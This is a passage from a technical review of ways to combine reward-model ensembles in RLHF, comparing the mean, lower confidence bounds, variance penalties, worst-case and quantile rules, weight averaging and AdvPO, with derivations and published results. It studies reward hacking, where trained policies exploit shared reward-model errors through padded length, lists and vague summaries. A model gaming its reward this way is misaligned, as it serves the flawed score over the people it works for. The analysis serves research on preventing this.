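| 220 million | fine-tuning | −0.389 | −0.359 | 1.503 | 1.585 |
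| 220 million | pretraining | −0.343 | −0.250 | 1.750 | 1.696 |
| 770 million | fine-tuning | 1.659 | 1.579 | 2.204 | 2.188 |
| 770 million | pretraining | 2.037 | 2.019 | 2.293 | 2.293 |
| 3 billion | fine-tuning | 2.356 | 2.171 | 2.562 | 2.478 |
| 3 billion | pretraining | 2.366 | 2.398 | 2.651 | 2.688 |

The bound beats the mean in five comparisons, loses in six and ties in one. On average it scores 0.014 lower, which is negligible. The smallest reward models again benefit most, with the bound beating the mean in three of four cases.

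The judge, a larger reward model, may have made both rules look better than they were, because it was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles and may share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also prompted a language model, PaLM 2, to compare responses from policies trained with the largest reward models. PaLM 2's comparisons showed more overoptimization under reinforcement learning than the judge's scores did.

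### A later comparison that favours the mean

In *Upcycled and Merged MoE Reward Model for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Fu (2025) trained a new kind of reward model with several parallel subnetworks, called experts, then merged the experts into one network of ordinary size. The baselines were ensembles of four 1.1-billion-parameter reward models, combined by the mean, the variance penalty or the worst-case rule.

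Fu trained a policy with each method and compared their responses. The figures below are the merged model's win rate minus its loss rate, in percentage points, so a lower number means the other method did better.

| Merged reward model | Against the mean | Against the variance penalty | Against the worst-case rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four experts | −5.3 | +6.9 | +17.4 |
| Six experts | +4.4 | +10.2 | +16.8 |

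The mean was the strongest opponent for both versions, followed by the variance penalty. This ranks the two only indirectly, because the ensemble policies were not compared with one another. Fu also doesn't state the λ used for the variance penalty, which could have done worse than the mean because λ was badly chosen.

The three rules were almost equally accurate on human preference data. Averaged over three test sets, the ensemble agreed with the human choice 59.0% of the time under both the mean and the worst-case rule, and 59.4% under the variance penalty. Accuracy alone gave no reason to prefer any of them, although the resulting policies differed.

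### Why the experiments disagree

Label noise is one likely reason. Coste and colleagues flipped labels at random, so the reward models had no consistent wrong preference to learn from the noise. Much of the resulting error could then depend on the random seed, and disagreement between the models can reveal errors of that kind. Human labels are noisy too, but they also contain consistent mistakes that every reward model can learn. A penalty based on disagreement can therefore detect less of the error with human labels than with random flips, even at the same overall error rate.

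Reward-model size may also matter. The main experiments by Coste and colleagues used reward models a fifth as large as the smallest ones in Eisenstein and colleagues' study, where the bound helped small models more than large ones. But size can't be the whole explanation. In the noisy-label experiments, the variance penalty still clearly beat the mean under PPO with reward models of 1.3 billion parameters. On helpfulness, the bound did worse than the mean in best-of-n sampling even with the smallest reward models.

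The experiments also differed greatly in how hard they searched. The largest of 32 independent normal errors averages about 2.1 standard deviations, compared with 3.9 for the largest of 12,500. A mean that works well with 32 or 64 candidates could therefore fail with thousands. Weak search doesn't explain the reinforcement learning results, though. Eisenstein and colleagues' policies moved much further from the starting model than best-of-n sampling did, far enough to overoptimize, and the bound still gave no consistent advantage.

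The penalties also differ in form. A response with a σ of 2 gets four times the penalty of one with a σ of 0.5 under the bound, but 16 times under the variance rule. A variance penalty can therefore reject a few extreme responses while barely changing the ranking of the rest. None of these experiments compared the two penalties on the same ensemble, so how much this difference contributes is unknown.

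### When a range of widths gives similar results

As the switch-point formula implies, the width can change a choice only when candidates differ in their disagreement. A simple model of best-of-n sampling shows how much this limits the width's effect. For the candidates to one prompt, τ is the standard deviation of their ensemble means and ω is the standard deviation of their σ values. The model assumes that μ and σ are independent and roughly normal, and that responses with a given μ and σ have an average true reward of μ − cσ, as in the earlier argument for the bound. The best width is then k = c.

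Best-of-n sampling improves the expected true reward in proportion to the covariance between the score and the true reward, divided by the standard deviation of the score. Compared with the best width, a width of k therefore achieves this share of the improvement:

(τ² + c·k·ω²) / √[(τ² + k²ω²)(τ² + c²ω²)].

The table gives the share when a width of 1 is best (c = 1) and when disagreement carries no information about quality (c = 0).

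| ω/τ | c = 1: mean | c = 1: k = 1 | c = 1: k = 2 | c = 0: mean | c = 0: k = 1 | c = 0: k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 98% | 100% | 98% | 100% | 98% | 93% |
| 0.5 | 89% | 100% | 95% | 100% | 89% | 71% |
| 1.0 | 71% | 100% | 95% | 100% | 71% | 45% |

When disagreement varies little between candidates, the mean and the bound give almost the same result even if one of them is the correct rule, so an experiment would need many seeds to tell them apart. When disagreement varies more, a penalty can help or hurt considerably, but its exact width still matters less than whether a penalty is appropriate. With ω/τ = 0.5 and c = 1, any width between 0.5 and 2 achieves at least about 95% of the possible improvement, compared with 89% for the mean.

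The first row fits Eisenstein and colleagues' results for summaries with the largest reward models and varying pretraining seeds. Judging by the runs with the strongest KL penalty, the starting policy scores about −1 on their scale, so the mean's score of 0.831 is an improvement of about 1.8. The bound scores 0.050 lower than the mean, a loss of about 3% of that improvement. If disagreement carried no information in this experiment, a 3% loss at k = 1 would imply that ω was about a quarter of τ.

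The normal model leaves out rare candidates with extreme disagreement, which a search over 12,500 responses is likely to find. Suppose such a candidate has an ensemble mean 1 unit higher than an ordinary one, with a standard deviation of 3 rather than 0.5. The bound ranks it below the ordinary candidate at any width above 0.4, and the variance penalty does the same at any λ above about 0.11. Once the coefficient is large enough to rule out the extreme candidates, increasing it further changes little until it distorts the choice among ordinary ones. This could explain why the mean failed with noisy labels while a range of λ values worked.

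### Errors that all the reward models share

Widening the bound can't correct an error that every reward model makes to the same degree, and it can increase the overrated response's lead. Suppose response A is padded and has a true reward of 1.0, but all the reward models overrate it by about 1.0, with a σ of 0.1. Response B has a true reward of 1.5, no shared error and a σ of 0.3. A's mean score is 0.5 higher than B's. With the lower bound, the gap grows to 0.7 at k = 1 and 0.9 at k = 2, because the models' scores vary less for A than for B.

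Eisenstein and colleagues found several patterns of this kind when they trained policies against the mean of five 770-million-parameter reward models with different pretraining seeds, and against each model separately. When they trained for good summaries, both the summaries and the longest passage copied from the original post became about twice as long. In the preference data, the summaries people preferred were only slightly longer than the ones they rejected. When they trained for factual accuracy, the summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that can be wrong. Length changed in the same direction for the individual reward models as for the ensemble.

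The lists in helpful answers are a less clear case, because only three of the five members led to as many lists when used alone as the ensemble did. Suppose that these three each add 1 to the score of an answer in list form and the other two add nothing. The mean then adds 0.6 for a list, and the members' standard deviation is 0.49. A bound with k = 1 would reduce this reward to 0.11, and k = 1.22 would cancel it. A wide enough bound can therefore correct an error that most members make, as long as some don't.

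Eisenstein and colleagues' best-of-n scores indicate that reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network share much of their error. When a 3-billion-parameter reward model was used to choose the best of 64 summaries for each prompt, it gave the chosen summaries an average score of 2.88. Other reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network scored these summaries 2.63 on average, and reward models with different pretraining seeds scored them 2.35. Varying only the fine-tuning seed thus revealed less than half of the overestimate that varying the pretraining seed did, and about a quarter with the smallest reward models. Neither comparison would reveal bias from the preference data itself.

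#### A theorem about larger ensembles

Training more reward models doesn't remove a shared error either. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* proves this for the ensemble mean, treating the K reward models as independent draws from all possible training runs. Let r̄ be the average score over all those runs and r* the true reward. As K grows, the true reward of the policy that is optimal for the ensemble mean approaches that of the policy that is optimal for r̄, and the expected gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√K. The ensemble leads to the best possible policy under the KL penalty if r̄ equals r*, but otherwise the policy inherits the runs' shared bias.

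The proof starts with two policies that are optimal for different rewards, r and s, under the same KL penalty. Their true rewards differ by at most

C · (standard deviation of r*) · (root-mean-square difference between r and s),

where both of the bracketed quantities are computed over the starting policy's responses. The distance between the ensemble mean and r̄ shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, because averaging K independent draws divides their variance by K. Substituting the two rewards for r and s gives the result.

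The theorem's limit is more useful than its rate. If scores lie between −M and M, the constant C can be as large as exp(2M/β)/β. With M = 1, that is about 7.4 for β = 1 and about 4.9 billion for β = 0.1. So when β is small, the theorem doesn't guarantee that an ensemble of practical size comes close to its limit.

The paper also shows why shared errors do so much damage when the KL penalty is weak. In the ideal policy, overestimating a response's reward by b multiplies its odds relative to a correctly scored response by exp(b/β). With β = 0.1, an overestimate of 0.5 multiplies those odds by about 148.

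The theorem covers only the mean, but the same reasoning extends to the lower confidence bound. As the ensemble grows, σ approaches the spread of scores over all training runs, which can be written s(x, y). The bound then approaches r̄ − k·s. For this to rank all responses by their true reward with the correct gaps between them, it must hold that

r̄(x, y) − r*(x, y) = k · s(x, y) + a constant for each prompt.

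So a single width can fully correct the shared bias only if, across all responses, the bias rises in proportion to the reward models' disagreement. This condition fails if, for example, the models all reward length but agree about long answers as closely as they do about short ones.

#### Responses far from the training data

Shared errors probably become more common as the policy moves away from the preference data. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* tested this with a 7-billion-parameter policy and an 8-billion-parameter gold model. Dai and colleagues called a response unsupported if at least one of its tokens was extremely unlikely to appear at that point in the preference data. When comparing two responses, a proxy reward model picked the same one as the gold model 75.9% of the time for supported responses but only 58.1% for unsupported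 ones. The share of unsupported responses grew during training.

They also trained policies with ensembles of four reward models, at sizes of 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. Both the variance penalty and the worst-case rule still led to overoptimization, which they attribute to reward models overrating the same unfamiliar responses. Their own method gives unsupported tokens the lowest possible value, whether or not the reward models disagree. It prevented the decline in gold score and reached the highest scores.

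This is evidence that disagreement misses important errors, but a better coefficient might have helped. The description of the variance penalty presents λ as a setting to choose and gives no value for it. Without an ensemble-mean baseline, we also can't tell from the experiment whether the penalty reduced overoptimization or had no effect.

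## Can the KL coefficient set the width?

A developer who penalizes disagreement has to choose a coefficient for the penalty. Most PPO runs already include a KL coefficient, β, and in June 2026 Hahami and colleagues proposed using it to set the variance coefficient, λ. Their rule is λ = 1/(2β), which removes the need for a separate search for λ. The rule does not set the width k, but a small change to the argument produces the lower confidence bound and gives k a meaning too.

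### An adversary who pays for distortion

Hahami and colleagues treat the reward of a response as uncertain and describe it by a probability distribution p, which the scores of an ensemble can approximate. They then imagine an adversary who replaces p with another distribution Q in order to make the average reward as low as possible. The adversary pays β for every nat of KL divergence between Q and p. (A nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural.) The effective reward, which training uses in place of the mean, is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

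min over Q of E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q, p).

To find the minimum, set the derivative with respect to Q(r) to zero, with a multiplier m that keeps the total probability at one:

r + β · (log[Q(r)/p(r)] + 1) − m = 0.

The solution makes Q(r) proportional to p(r) · e^(−r/β). The adversary moves probability towards low rewards, and moves more of it when β is small. For this Q, the log ratio log[Q(r)/p(r)] equals −r/β − log E[e^(−r/β)]. Substituting it into the total cancels the average reward and leaves

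effective reward = −β · log E[e^(−r/β)],

where the expectation is over the original distribution p. In finance this quantity is known as the entropic risk measure, up to its sign. Written as a series, it is

μ − σ²/(2β) + κ₃/(6β²) − κ₄/(24β³) + …

Here κ₃ is the third central moment, which is negative when the distribution has a long lower tail, and κ₄ depends on how heavy the tails are. For a normal distribution, every term after the second is zero, so the effective reward is exactly μ − σ²/(2β), which is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β).

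The ensemble mean and the worst-case rule are the two limits of the exact formula. As β grows, the penalty on distortion deters the adversary, and the effective reward approaches the mean. As β approaches zero, the penalty vanishes, the adversary puts all the probability on the lowest score, and the effective reward approaches that score. With K reward models, the average of e^(−r/β) is at least 1/K times its value at the lowest score, so the effective reward is never more than β · log K above the lowest score. For five reward models and β = 0.1, the gap is at most about 0.16.

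### The same coefficient can also reward disagreement

The derivation requires a pessimistic starting point. Hahami and colleagues also give a Bayesian version, in which a response counts as "optimal" with probability e^(r/β), after shifting the rewards so that none is above zero. Averaging that probability over the uncertain reward leads to

β · log E[e^(r/β)],

which is μ + σ²/(2β) for a normal distribution. The size of the adjustment is the same, but disagreement now raises a response's score.

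The ideal policy multiplies the starting probability of each response by exp(score/β), so reward model i alone would give a response the weight exp(r_i/β). The ensemble mean is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of these weights, the Bayesian version to taking their arithmetic mean, and the adversarial version to taking their harmonic mean. For response A from the earlier example, with scores of 2.0, 2.2, 1.9, 2.1 and 0.8, the resulting scores at β = 1 are 1.80, 1.90 and 1.64, respectively.

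All three have a principled argument behind them. The ensemble mean, which applies no penalty, maximizes the expected objective if the scores are draws from a correct posterior. So β can set the size of a penalty only after someone has decided to apply one.

### A fixed budget gives the lower confidence bound

Suppose that the adversary, instead of paying for each nat, may spend up to ρ nats on each response for free. The effective reward is then the lowest average over all distributions Q with KL(Q, p) ≤ ρ. *Model-Free Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning with Sample Complexity Analysis* (2025) uses a standard formula for this kind of minimum, which turns the budget back into a price α:

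max over α > 0 of −α · log E[e^(−r/α)] − αρ.

For a normal distribution the expression to maximize is μ − σ²/(2α) − αρ. Its derivative is zero at α = σ/√(2ρ), and putting that price back in gives

μ − √(2ρ) · σ.

This is the lower confidence bound with k = √(2ρ). *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey, proves the corresponding result for losses, where the adversary adds √(2ρ) standard deviations, and credits it to Hu and Hong (2013). The worst-case distribution is the original normal curve shifted by k standard deviations, with its shape unchanged.

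| Width k | Budget ρ in nats |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 1.645 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 2 |

*RewardUQ* uses widths of 2 and 0.5 for two kinds of uncertainty estimate, so the adversary's budget differs between them by a factor of 16.

The two penalties reflect different assumptions about where the reward models are likely to be wrong. Under the bound, the adversary uses the same number of nats on every response, so doubling σ doubles the penalty. Under the variance penalty, each nat is penalized at the same rate on every response, and the adversary distorts more where distortion has more effect. It uses σ²/(2β²) nats on a response, so doubling σ quadruples the penalty. A developer who thinks the models' worst errors are concentrated in the responses they disagree about most has a reason to prefer the variance penalty.

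No single k reproduces the rule λ = 1/(2β), because the matching budget changes from one response to the next. Conversely, the bound with k = 1 corresponds to α = σ, which is 0.51 for response A and 0.06 for response B.

The budget can also be compared with the amount of search in best-of-n sampling. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* proves that if the ensemble mean's errors are centred on zero and have normal-like tails with variance v, the mean overstates the quality of the response selected from n candidates by at most √(2v · log n) on average. This is the penalty an adversary could impose with a budget of log n nats. The corresponding width is 3.0 for 100 candidates and 4.3 for 12,500, close to the widths from the union bound. The usual k = 1 corresponds to a search over fewer than two candidates. But v is the variance of the mean's actual error, which σ² does not measure.

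### The rule at published settings

The rule still holds when the reward scale changes. If a developer doubles all the rewards, λ must halve, as shown earlier, and β must double to keep the same policy, which halves 1/(2β) too.

The size of the penalty is harder to accept. Coste and colleagues used β = 0.01 for PPO, which implies λ = 50. That is 100 to 500 times the values they used, 0.5 and 0.1. A λ of 0.1 would require β = 5. Zhang, Chen and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.02, which implies λ = 25. For two responses with standard deviations near 0.5, that is equivalent to a width of about 25, but they used a width of 1.

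The next table applies the rule to responses A and B, which have means of 1.8 and 1.5 and variances (with K as the divisor) of 0.26 and 0.004. "Normal" is μ − σ²/(2β), and "exact" is −β · log E[e^(−r/β)] computed from the five scores.

| β | λ | A, normal | A, exact | B, normal | B, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50 | −11.20 | 0.82 | 1.30 | 1.42 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.96 | 1.48 | 1.48 |
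| 1 | 0.5 | 1.67 | 1.64 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

At β = 0.01, the normal formula gives A a score of −11.2, although no reward model scored it below 0.8. The exact formula gives 0.82, almost the same as the 0.8 from the worst-case rule. The normal formula even puts B below its lowest score of 1.4, although the models nearly agree on B. With five models, the normal formula gives a response less than its lowest score whenever the standard deviation of its scores is more than 4β, which is 0.04 here.

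The value of −11.2 would be correct if the uncertainty about A were normally distributed, because a normal distribution has no lower limit. The adversary would then lower A's average reward by 26, or 51 standard deviations, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 1,300 nats. Five scores contain no information about the shape of a distribution that far from its mean. If the adversary may only reweight the five scores, the KL divergence is at most log 5, or about 1.6 nats.

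The large coefficient also magnifies details that hardly mattered before. Dividing by K − 1 instead of K when computing the variance changes A's score from −11.2 to −14.5, a difference more than ten times the gap between the two means. The coefficient also multiplies the random error in a variance estimated from only five models.

Hahami and colleagues recommend the normal formula as the default for small ensembles, because a few scores give poor estimates of κ₃ and the terms after it. The exact formula also comes out too high on average when computed from a few scores. But in their own example of ten reward models, where eight score a suspect response highly and two score it low, the normal formula falls below the lowest score as β shrinks. They say that no distribution over the ensemble's scores could justify such values. For A, the normal formula drops below the lowest score when β is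 under 0.13, a range that includes the KL coefficients of 0.01 and 0.1 that Coste and colleagues used.

At β = 1 the normal formula instead scores A slightly too high. It leaves out the κ₃ term, which is −0.03 here because the fifth model's low score gives A a long lower tail. The exact formula switches from A to B at β ≈ 0.56 and the normal one at β ≈ 0.43, so they pick different responses between these values.

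The exact formula might still train a good policy. At small β it is nearly the worst-case rule, which did about as well as the variance penalty in experiments by Coste and colleagues. But a developer who wants the worst-case rule can use it directly, without deriving it from β.

Hahami and colleagues also read too much into the success of the variance penalty. They suggest it works because the scores of real ensembles are roughly symmetric with a single peak, which would make the normal formula accurate. But a penalty as small as λ = 0.1 would work equally well for almost any shape of distribution. It corresponds to a KL coefficient of 5 for the adversary, and at that value the κ₃ term for A is about −0.001, even though A's scores are far from symmetric.

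### One coefficient with two jobs

The KL penalty on the policy already protects against errors in the reward. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, showed that maximizing reward minus β times the KL divergence is the same as playing against an adversary who may change the reward function within certain limits. The worst change for a given policy lowers the reward of each response by

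β · log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)].

The adversary lowers the rewards of responses that training has made more likely. If a response has become 1,000 times as likely, the worst-case change lowers its reward by 0.69 at β = 0.1 but by only 0.07 at β = 0.01.

The proposed rule adds a second adversary, and β affects the two in opposite ways. Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the protection from the policy's KL penalty ten times weaker and the variance penalty ten times stronger. For a response with σ = 0.5, the variance penalty rises from 1.25 to 12.5. Some compensation makes sense, since a policy under a weaker KL penalty can exploit errors more. The two protections also aren't redundant, because the KL penalty doesn't depend on where the reward models disagree. But the analysis of the first adversary doesn't imply that the second should have the same coefficient.

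Tying λ to β could also cause problems during training. As *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) notes, developers often adjust β during training to keep the KL divergence near a target. They raise β when the divergence gets too high. If λ = 1/(2β), doubling β halves the penalty on disagreement just when the policy has moved into less familiar text. The stronger KL penalty may make up for this, but the reward function would still change every time β did.

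The rule agrees with other theory at large β, where the penalty fades and the ensemble mean is enough, as Hahami and colleagues point out. The guarantee that Wu and colleagues proved for the plain estimate also weakens as β falls. Their version for training that keeps collecting new comparisons contains the factor e^(1/β), which is 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. But the theorem doesn't justify using a penalty of exactly σ²/(2β) to compensate for the weaker guarantee.

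Both adversaries also need distributions with light tails. If the probability of low rewards falls more slowly than exponentially, E[e^(−r/β)] is infinite and the effective reward is minus infinity at every β. A fixed budget doesn't help, since *What's in a ball?* (2015) warns that even an arbitrarily small KL budget around a heavy-tailed distribution admits alternatives with infinite expected value. This problem doesn't show up in an ensemble because its scores are always finite. Hahami and colleagues suggest quantile-based penalties for heavy-tailed distributions.

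### Calibration and the factor c

Hahami and colleagues concede that the two KL coefficients play different roles and need not be equal. They set them equal "for simplicity" and allow the adversary's price to be c · β, where c expresses how pessimistic the developer wants to be. The variance coefficient is then

λ = 1/(2cβ).

At β = 0.01, c would have to be 500 to reproduce the published setting of λ = 0.1, and 100 to reproduce λ = 0.5. Unlike λ, c has no units, so a value of c is more likely to carry over to a reward model with a different scale, but that value still has to be chosen.

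They also concede that calibration becomes essential once λ is fixed, and suggest that a freely tuned λ may have been compensating for miscalibration. Miscalibration could explain the gap between 50 and 0.1 only if the ensemble's measured standard deviation, σ, were far too large. If the true standard deviation is m times σ, the rule should use m²/(2β). Matching λ = 0.1 then requires m² = 0.002, which means σ would have to be about 22 times too large. But the evidence on shared errors suggests that σ is usually too small, and correcting for that would increase the prescribed penalty.

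The expression "variance divided by 2β" does have some independent support, but for a different variance. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, study a policy optimized against an imperfect reward r when the true reward is h. They measure its loss as the shortfall in true reward minus the KL penalty, compared with the best possible policy. In the notation used here, they prove that the loss is at most

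C · Var(h − r)/(2β).

The variance is taken over responses from a chosen distribution, and C is large if that distribution rarely produces responses that the optimized policies favour. The theorem confirms that a given error does more damage when β is small. But Var(h − r) measures how the actual error varies across responses, including error that all the reward models share. The rule uses the models' disagreement about a single response, which leaves out the shared error. Checking whether σ² is the right size to divide by 2β requires outside evidence, such as human judgments of new responses.

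### Removed or merged?

Hahami and colleagues report no training runs, and no published run appears to have tested λ = 1/(2β) as of early December 2026. Zhai and colleagues and *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* use a coefficient for uncertainty that is separate from β. *TAP* (2026) trains with the entropic formula, but applies it to the spread of rewards across several sampled attempts at a task and uses its own risk parameter. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) gives uncertain samples less weight in each training update but does not subtract a penalty from their reward.

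With c = 1, the rule sets λ from β. A developer still has to search over β, and each value now determines both how far the policy may move and how strongly training penalizes disagreement. This search takes 12 training runs instead of the 60 in the earlier grid.

Searching in one dimension is worthwhile only if a good pair of coefficients lies on the line 2λβ = 1. Coste and colleagues used λ = 0.1 and β = 0.01, which gives 2λβ = 0.002. Under the rule, a moderate penalty such as λ = 1 would require β = 0.5, but a KL coefficient of 0.2 was already enough to hold back the single-model policies in their experiments. If the best settings lie away from the line, the developer has to bring back c and search in two dimensions again.

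Best-of-n sampling has no KL coefficient to derive a penalty from. Someone using it would have to choose β just for the adversary, which is the same as choosing λ.

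## Do rules without a coefficient avoid the choice?

Several methods guard against reward-model errors without using a width k, and two of the simplest have no coefficient at all. Most of these methods still lower the score of a doubtful response. Depending on the method, the number of reward models, a percentile, the size of a confidence set or a weight in the training loss determines by how much.

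### The number of reward models as a width

The worst-case rule gives each response the lowest of its K scores. Suppose the scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. The highest of K standard normal draws is below z with probability Φ(z)^K, so its average is

a_K = ∫ z · K · φ(z) · Φ(z)^(K−1) dz,

where φ is the normal density. By symmetry, the lowest score averages m − a_K · s. For three models the integral equals 3/(2√π), or about 0.85.

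| Reward models | Average gap between mean and lowest score, in units of s | Same gap in units of the measured σ | Possible range, in units of σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.17 | 0.71 to 1.41 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.38 | 0.50 to 2.00 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.67 | 0.33 to 3.00 |

(The gap is larger in units of σ because σ, with K as the divisor, tends to come out below s.)

The number of models therefore sets the width. Going from five models to ten raises the average penalty by about a third, even though ten models estimate the mean more accurately. An average width of 2 requires about 27 models. A width of 3.29, which the union bound gives for 100 candidates, requires about 1,200.

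The implied width also varies between responses because it depends on the direction of the disagreement. If one of five models scores a response below four others that agree, the lowest score is 2σ below the mean. If one model scores it above the other four, the gap is only 0.5σ. If a lone low score tends to mean that one model has detected a flaw, this sensitivity to direction is an advantage over σ, which doesn't distinguish the two cases. For responses A and B from the earlier example, the implied widths are 1.96 and 1.58.

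Relying on one score makes the rule noisier. With five models, the lowest score has a standard deviation of 0.67s, compared with 0.45s for the mean and 0.61s for a lower confidence bound that subtracts the same amount on average.

A developer can also use a score ranked between the lowest and the median. The second-lowest of five normally distributed scores averages 0.50 standard deviations below the mean. The median equals the mean on average, so choosing it amounts to choosing a width of zero.

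The median protects against badly wrong reward models, since two of five can give absurd scores without pushing it outside the range of the other three. But it can also ignore a single low score that is a warning. For response A, the fifth model's score of 0.8 pulls the mean down to 1.8, while the median stays at 2.0. The median also doesn't protect against an error that most of the models share. In the earlier example, where three of five models overrate lists by 1, the median rises by the full 1, more than the mean does, while the lowest score doesn't change. When errors are independent and normal, the median of five scores also has a 43% higher variance than their mean.

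### A quantile level instead of k

A reward model can also learn a low score directly. Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, trains a model to predict 19 quantiles of the ratings a response might receive, from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile. The training data contain absolute ratings for 19 attributes, such as helpfulness and safety. For a quantile level q, a prediction u and an actual rating v, the loss is

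q · (v − u) if v ≥ u, and (1 − q) · (u − v) otherwise.

At q = 0.05, the loss for predicting one point too high is 19 times the loss for predicting one point too low, so the best prediction is the value that 5% of the ratings fall below.

Using a quantile as the reward replaces the choice of k with a choice of q. For a normal distribution, the q-quantile is μ + Φ⁻¹(q) · σ, which is the lower confidence bound with k = −Φ⁻¹(q). Setting q to 0.05 gives k = 1.64, 0.16 gives about 1, 0.31 gives about 0.5, and 0.5 gives zero.

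The level q is easier to interpret, but a small change in it can reverse the ranking when raters are split. Suppose that 90% of raters give one response 0.9 and the rest give it 0.1, while everyone gives a second response 0.7. The first response has the higher mean, at 0.82. A reward based on the 5% quantile ranks the second response higher, whereas one based on the 15% quantile ranks the first higher.

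The spread in Dorka's model describes disagreement between ratings, which more data would not remove, whereas the spread in a reward-model ensemble is meant to measure errors that come from having too little data. If all raters overrate confident-sounding answers, the predicted 5% quantile for those answers will also be too high. Choosing q therefore mostly means deciding how much weight to give the least satisfied users.

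Dorka's method of combining the attributes may also exaggerate the spread. A second network assigns a weight to each attribute, and the model takes the weighted average of the attributes' quantiles at each level. This gives the correct quantile of the combined rating only if all the attributes rise and fall together. If 19 equally weighted attributes were independent and equally variable, the spread would be about 4.4 times too large.

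In his reinforcement learning experiment, Dorka used the whole predicted distribution instead of one quantile. The reward was the average of −e^(−ar), where a larger a puts more weight on low ratings. This reward ranks responses in the same order as the entropic formula from the previous section with β = 1/a, so a is still a coefficient that someone has to choose. Since the model predicts nothing below the 5% quantile, no value of a can make the rule more cautious than using that quantile alone.

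Dorka trained two 8-billion-parameter policies, one with this reward and one with the mean. The risk-averse policy had higher predicted quantiles between the 5% and 25% levels, and the predicted means were similar. But these predictions came from the same reward model used to train both policies, so they can't show whether the policies exploited its errors.

### Averaging the weights of reward models

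Weight averaging does not use disagreement between reward models. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes K reward models from the same pretrained network, then averages their weights to make a single model. The training runs differ in data order, learning rate and dropout rate (the share of units that training switches off at random). In one variant, they also start from different checkpoints of the same instruction-tuning run.

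Averaging the weights of two neural networks usually produces a network that performs poorly, but networks fine-tuned from the same starting weights can be averaged successfully. Ramé and colleagues confirmed this for reward models. For any mix of two models' weights, accuracy was at least as high as the average of the two models' accuracies in the same proportions.

A short calculation shows why the result contains no penalty for disagreement. Write θ_i for the weights of model i and θ̄ for their average. If the models are close together, the score from model i is approximately

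r(θ̄) + ∇r(θ̄) · (θ_i − θ̄).

The second term averages to zero over the models, so the ensemble mean is approximately r(θ̄), the score of the merged model. Any difference comes from the curvature of r, which can raise or lower the score of a response that the models disagree about. The merged network also produces only one score, so there is no σ to subtract.

Weight averaging instead guards against noisy labels and unfamiliar responses, and the averaged model takes no more compute to run than a single model. Each training run memorizes mislabelled examples differently, and averaging the weights tends to keep what the runs have in common. According to Ramé and colleagues, averaging the models' scores doesn't have this effect, because the memorized errors remain in the ensemble.

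Their main result, from January 2024, was that a summarization policy trained with the merged reward model beat one trained with a single reward model 79.4% of the time, as judged by a separate preference model. This comparison doesn't show how much weight averaging improves on an ensemble mean. Merging more models delayed overoptimization but did not prevent it, since the quality score eventually fell even with ten models.

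Later work extended WARM's weight averaging more than it tested it against ensembles. *WARP* (2024), by much of the same team, averages the weights of policies instead of reward models. The closest comparison with an ordinary ensemble is Fu's merged reward model, which had mixed results against the ensemble mean.

### One adversary for the whole policy

The lower confidence bound penalizes each response separately, as if the reward model could be wrong in a different way about each one. Zhang, Ton and colleagues developed their last-layer uncertainty estimate for adversarial policy optimization (AdvPO), which drops this assumption and searches for the single reward model that is worst for the policy as a whole.

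The reward is ŵ · e, where e is the embedding of a response in the reward model's last layer and ŵ is the fitted list of weights. The true weights should lie in a confidence set, which contains every w with

(w − ŵ)ᵀM(w − ŵ) ≤ b².

As before, M adds up the embeddings in the preference data, so the set is narrow in directions that the data cover well. The radius b determines its size.

AdvPO also needs a reference response for each prompt. Let g be the average embedding of the policy's responses minus the average embedding of the reference responses. The policy then maximizes

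min over w in the set of w · g − β · KL(π, π_ref).

The minimum has a closed form. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, (w − ŵ) · g can't be lower than −b · √(gᵀM⁻¹g), and it reaches this value at

w = ŵ − b · M⁻¹g / √(gᵀM⁻¹g).

The objective becomes

ŵ · g − b · √(gᵀM⁻¹g) − β · KL(π, π_ref).

This is a lower confidence bound on the policy's average lead over the reference responses, with b in place of k. During training, each response receives the reward ŵ · e − b · eᵀM⁻¹g / √(gᵀM⁻¹g). The second term lowers the reward for responses that move the policy further in the uncertain direction and raises it for responses that move the policy back.

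#### Why the penalty is smaller

Suppose the first of two features measures length and the second formality, M is the identity matrix and b is 1. The policy writes two kinds of response equally often, which differ from the references by (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both are longer than the references, but one is more formal and the other less. Penalizing each response separately gives each a penalty of √2, or about 1.41. AdvPO penalizes the average difference, which is (1, 0), so its penalty is 1. Whatever the true weight on formality is, it raises the reward of one kind as much as it lowers the reward of the other, so uncertainty about it cancels in the average. The uncertainty about length remains because both kinds are longer.

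The length of an average vector never exceeds the average length of the vectors. Zhang and colleagues use this fact to prove that, at the same b, AdvPO is less pessimistic than a separate penalty on each response. A developer could also make the separate penalties milder by choosing a smaller b, but that would weaken the protection against a shift in length too.

The penalty is zero when the policy's average embedding matches that of the reference responses. Without the references, the penalty would depend on the policy's average embedding alone, so even a policy that imitated good answers would be penalized. Using references helps if they are good, but poor ones push the policy in the wrong direction.

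#### Experiments

Zhang and colleagues first tested AdvPO with a gold model. They flipped 30% of the labels and removed the KL penalty to provoke overoptimization. PPO's gold score rose and then fell on both dialogues and summaries, while AdvPO's stayed high and its policy remained closer to the starting model.

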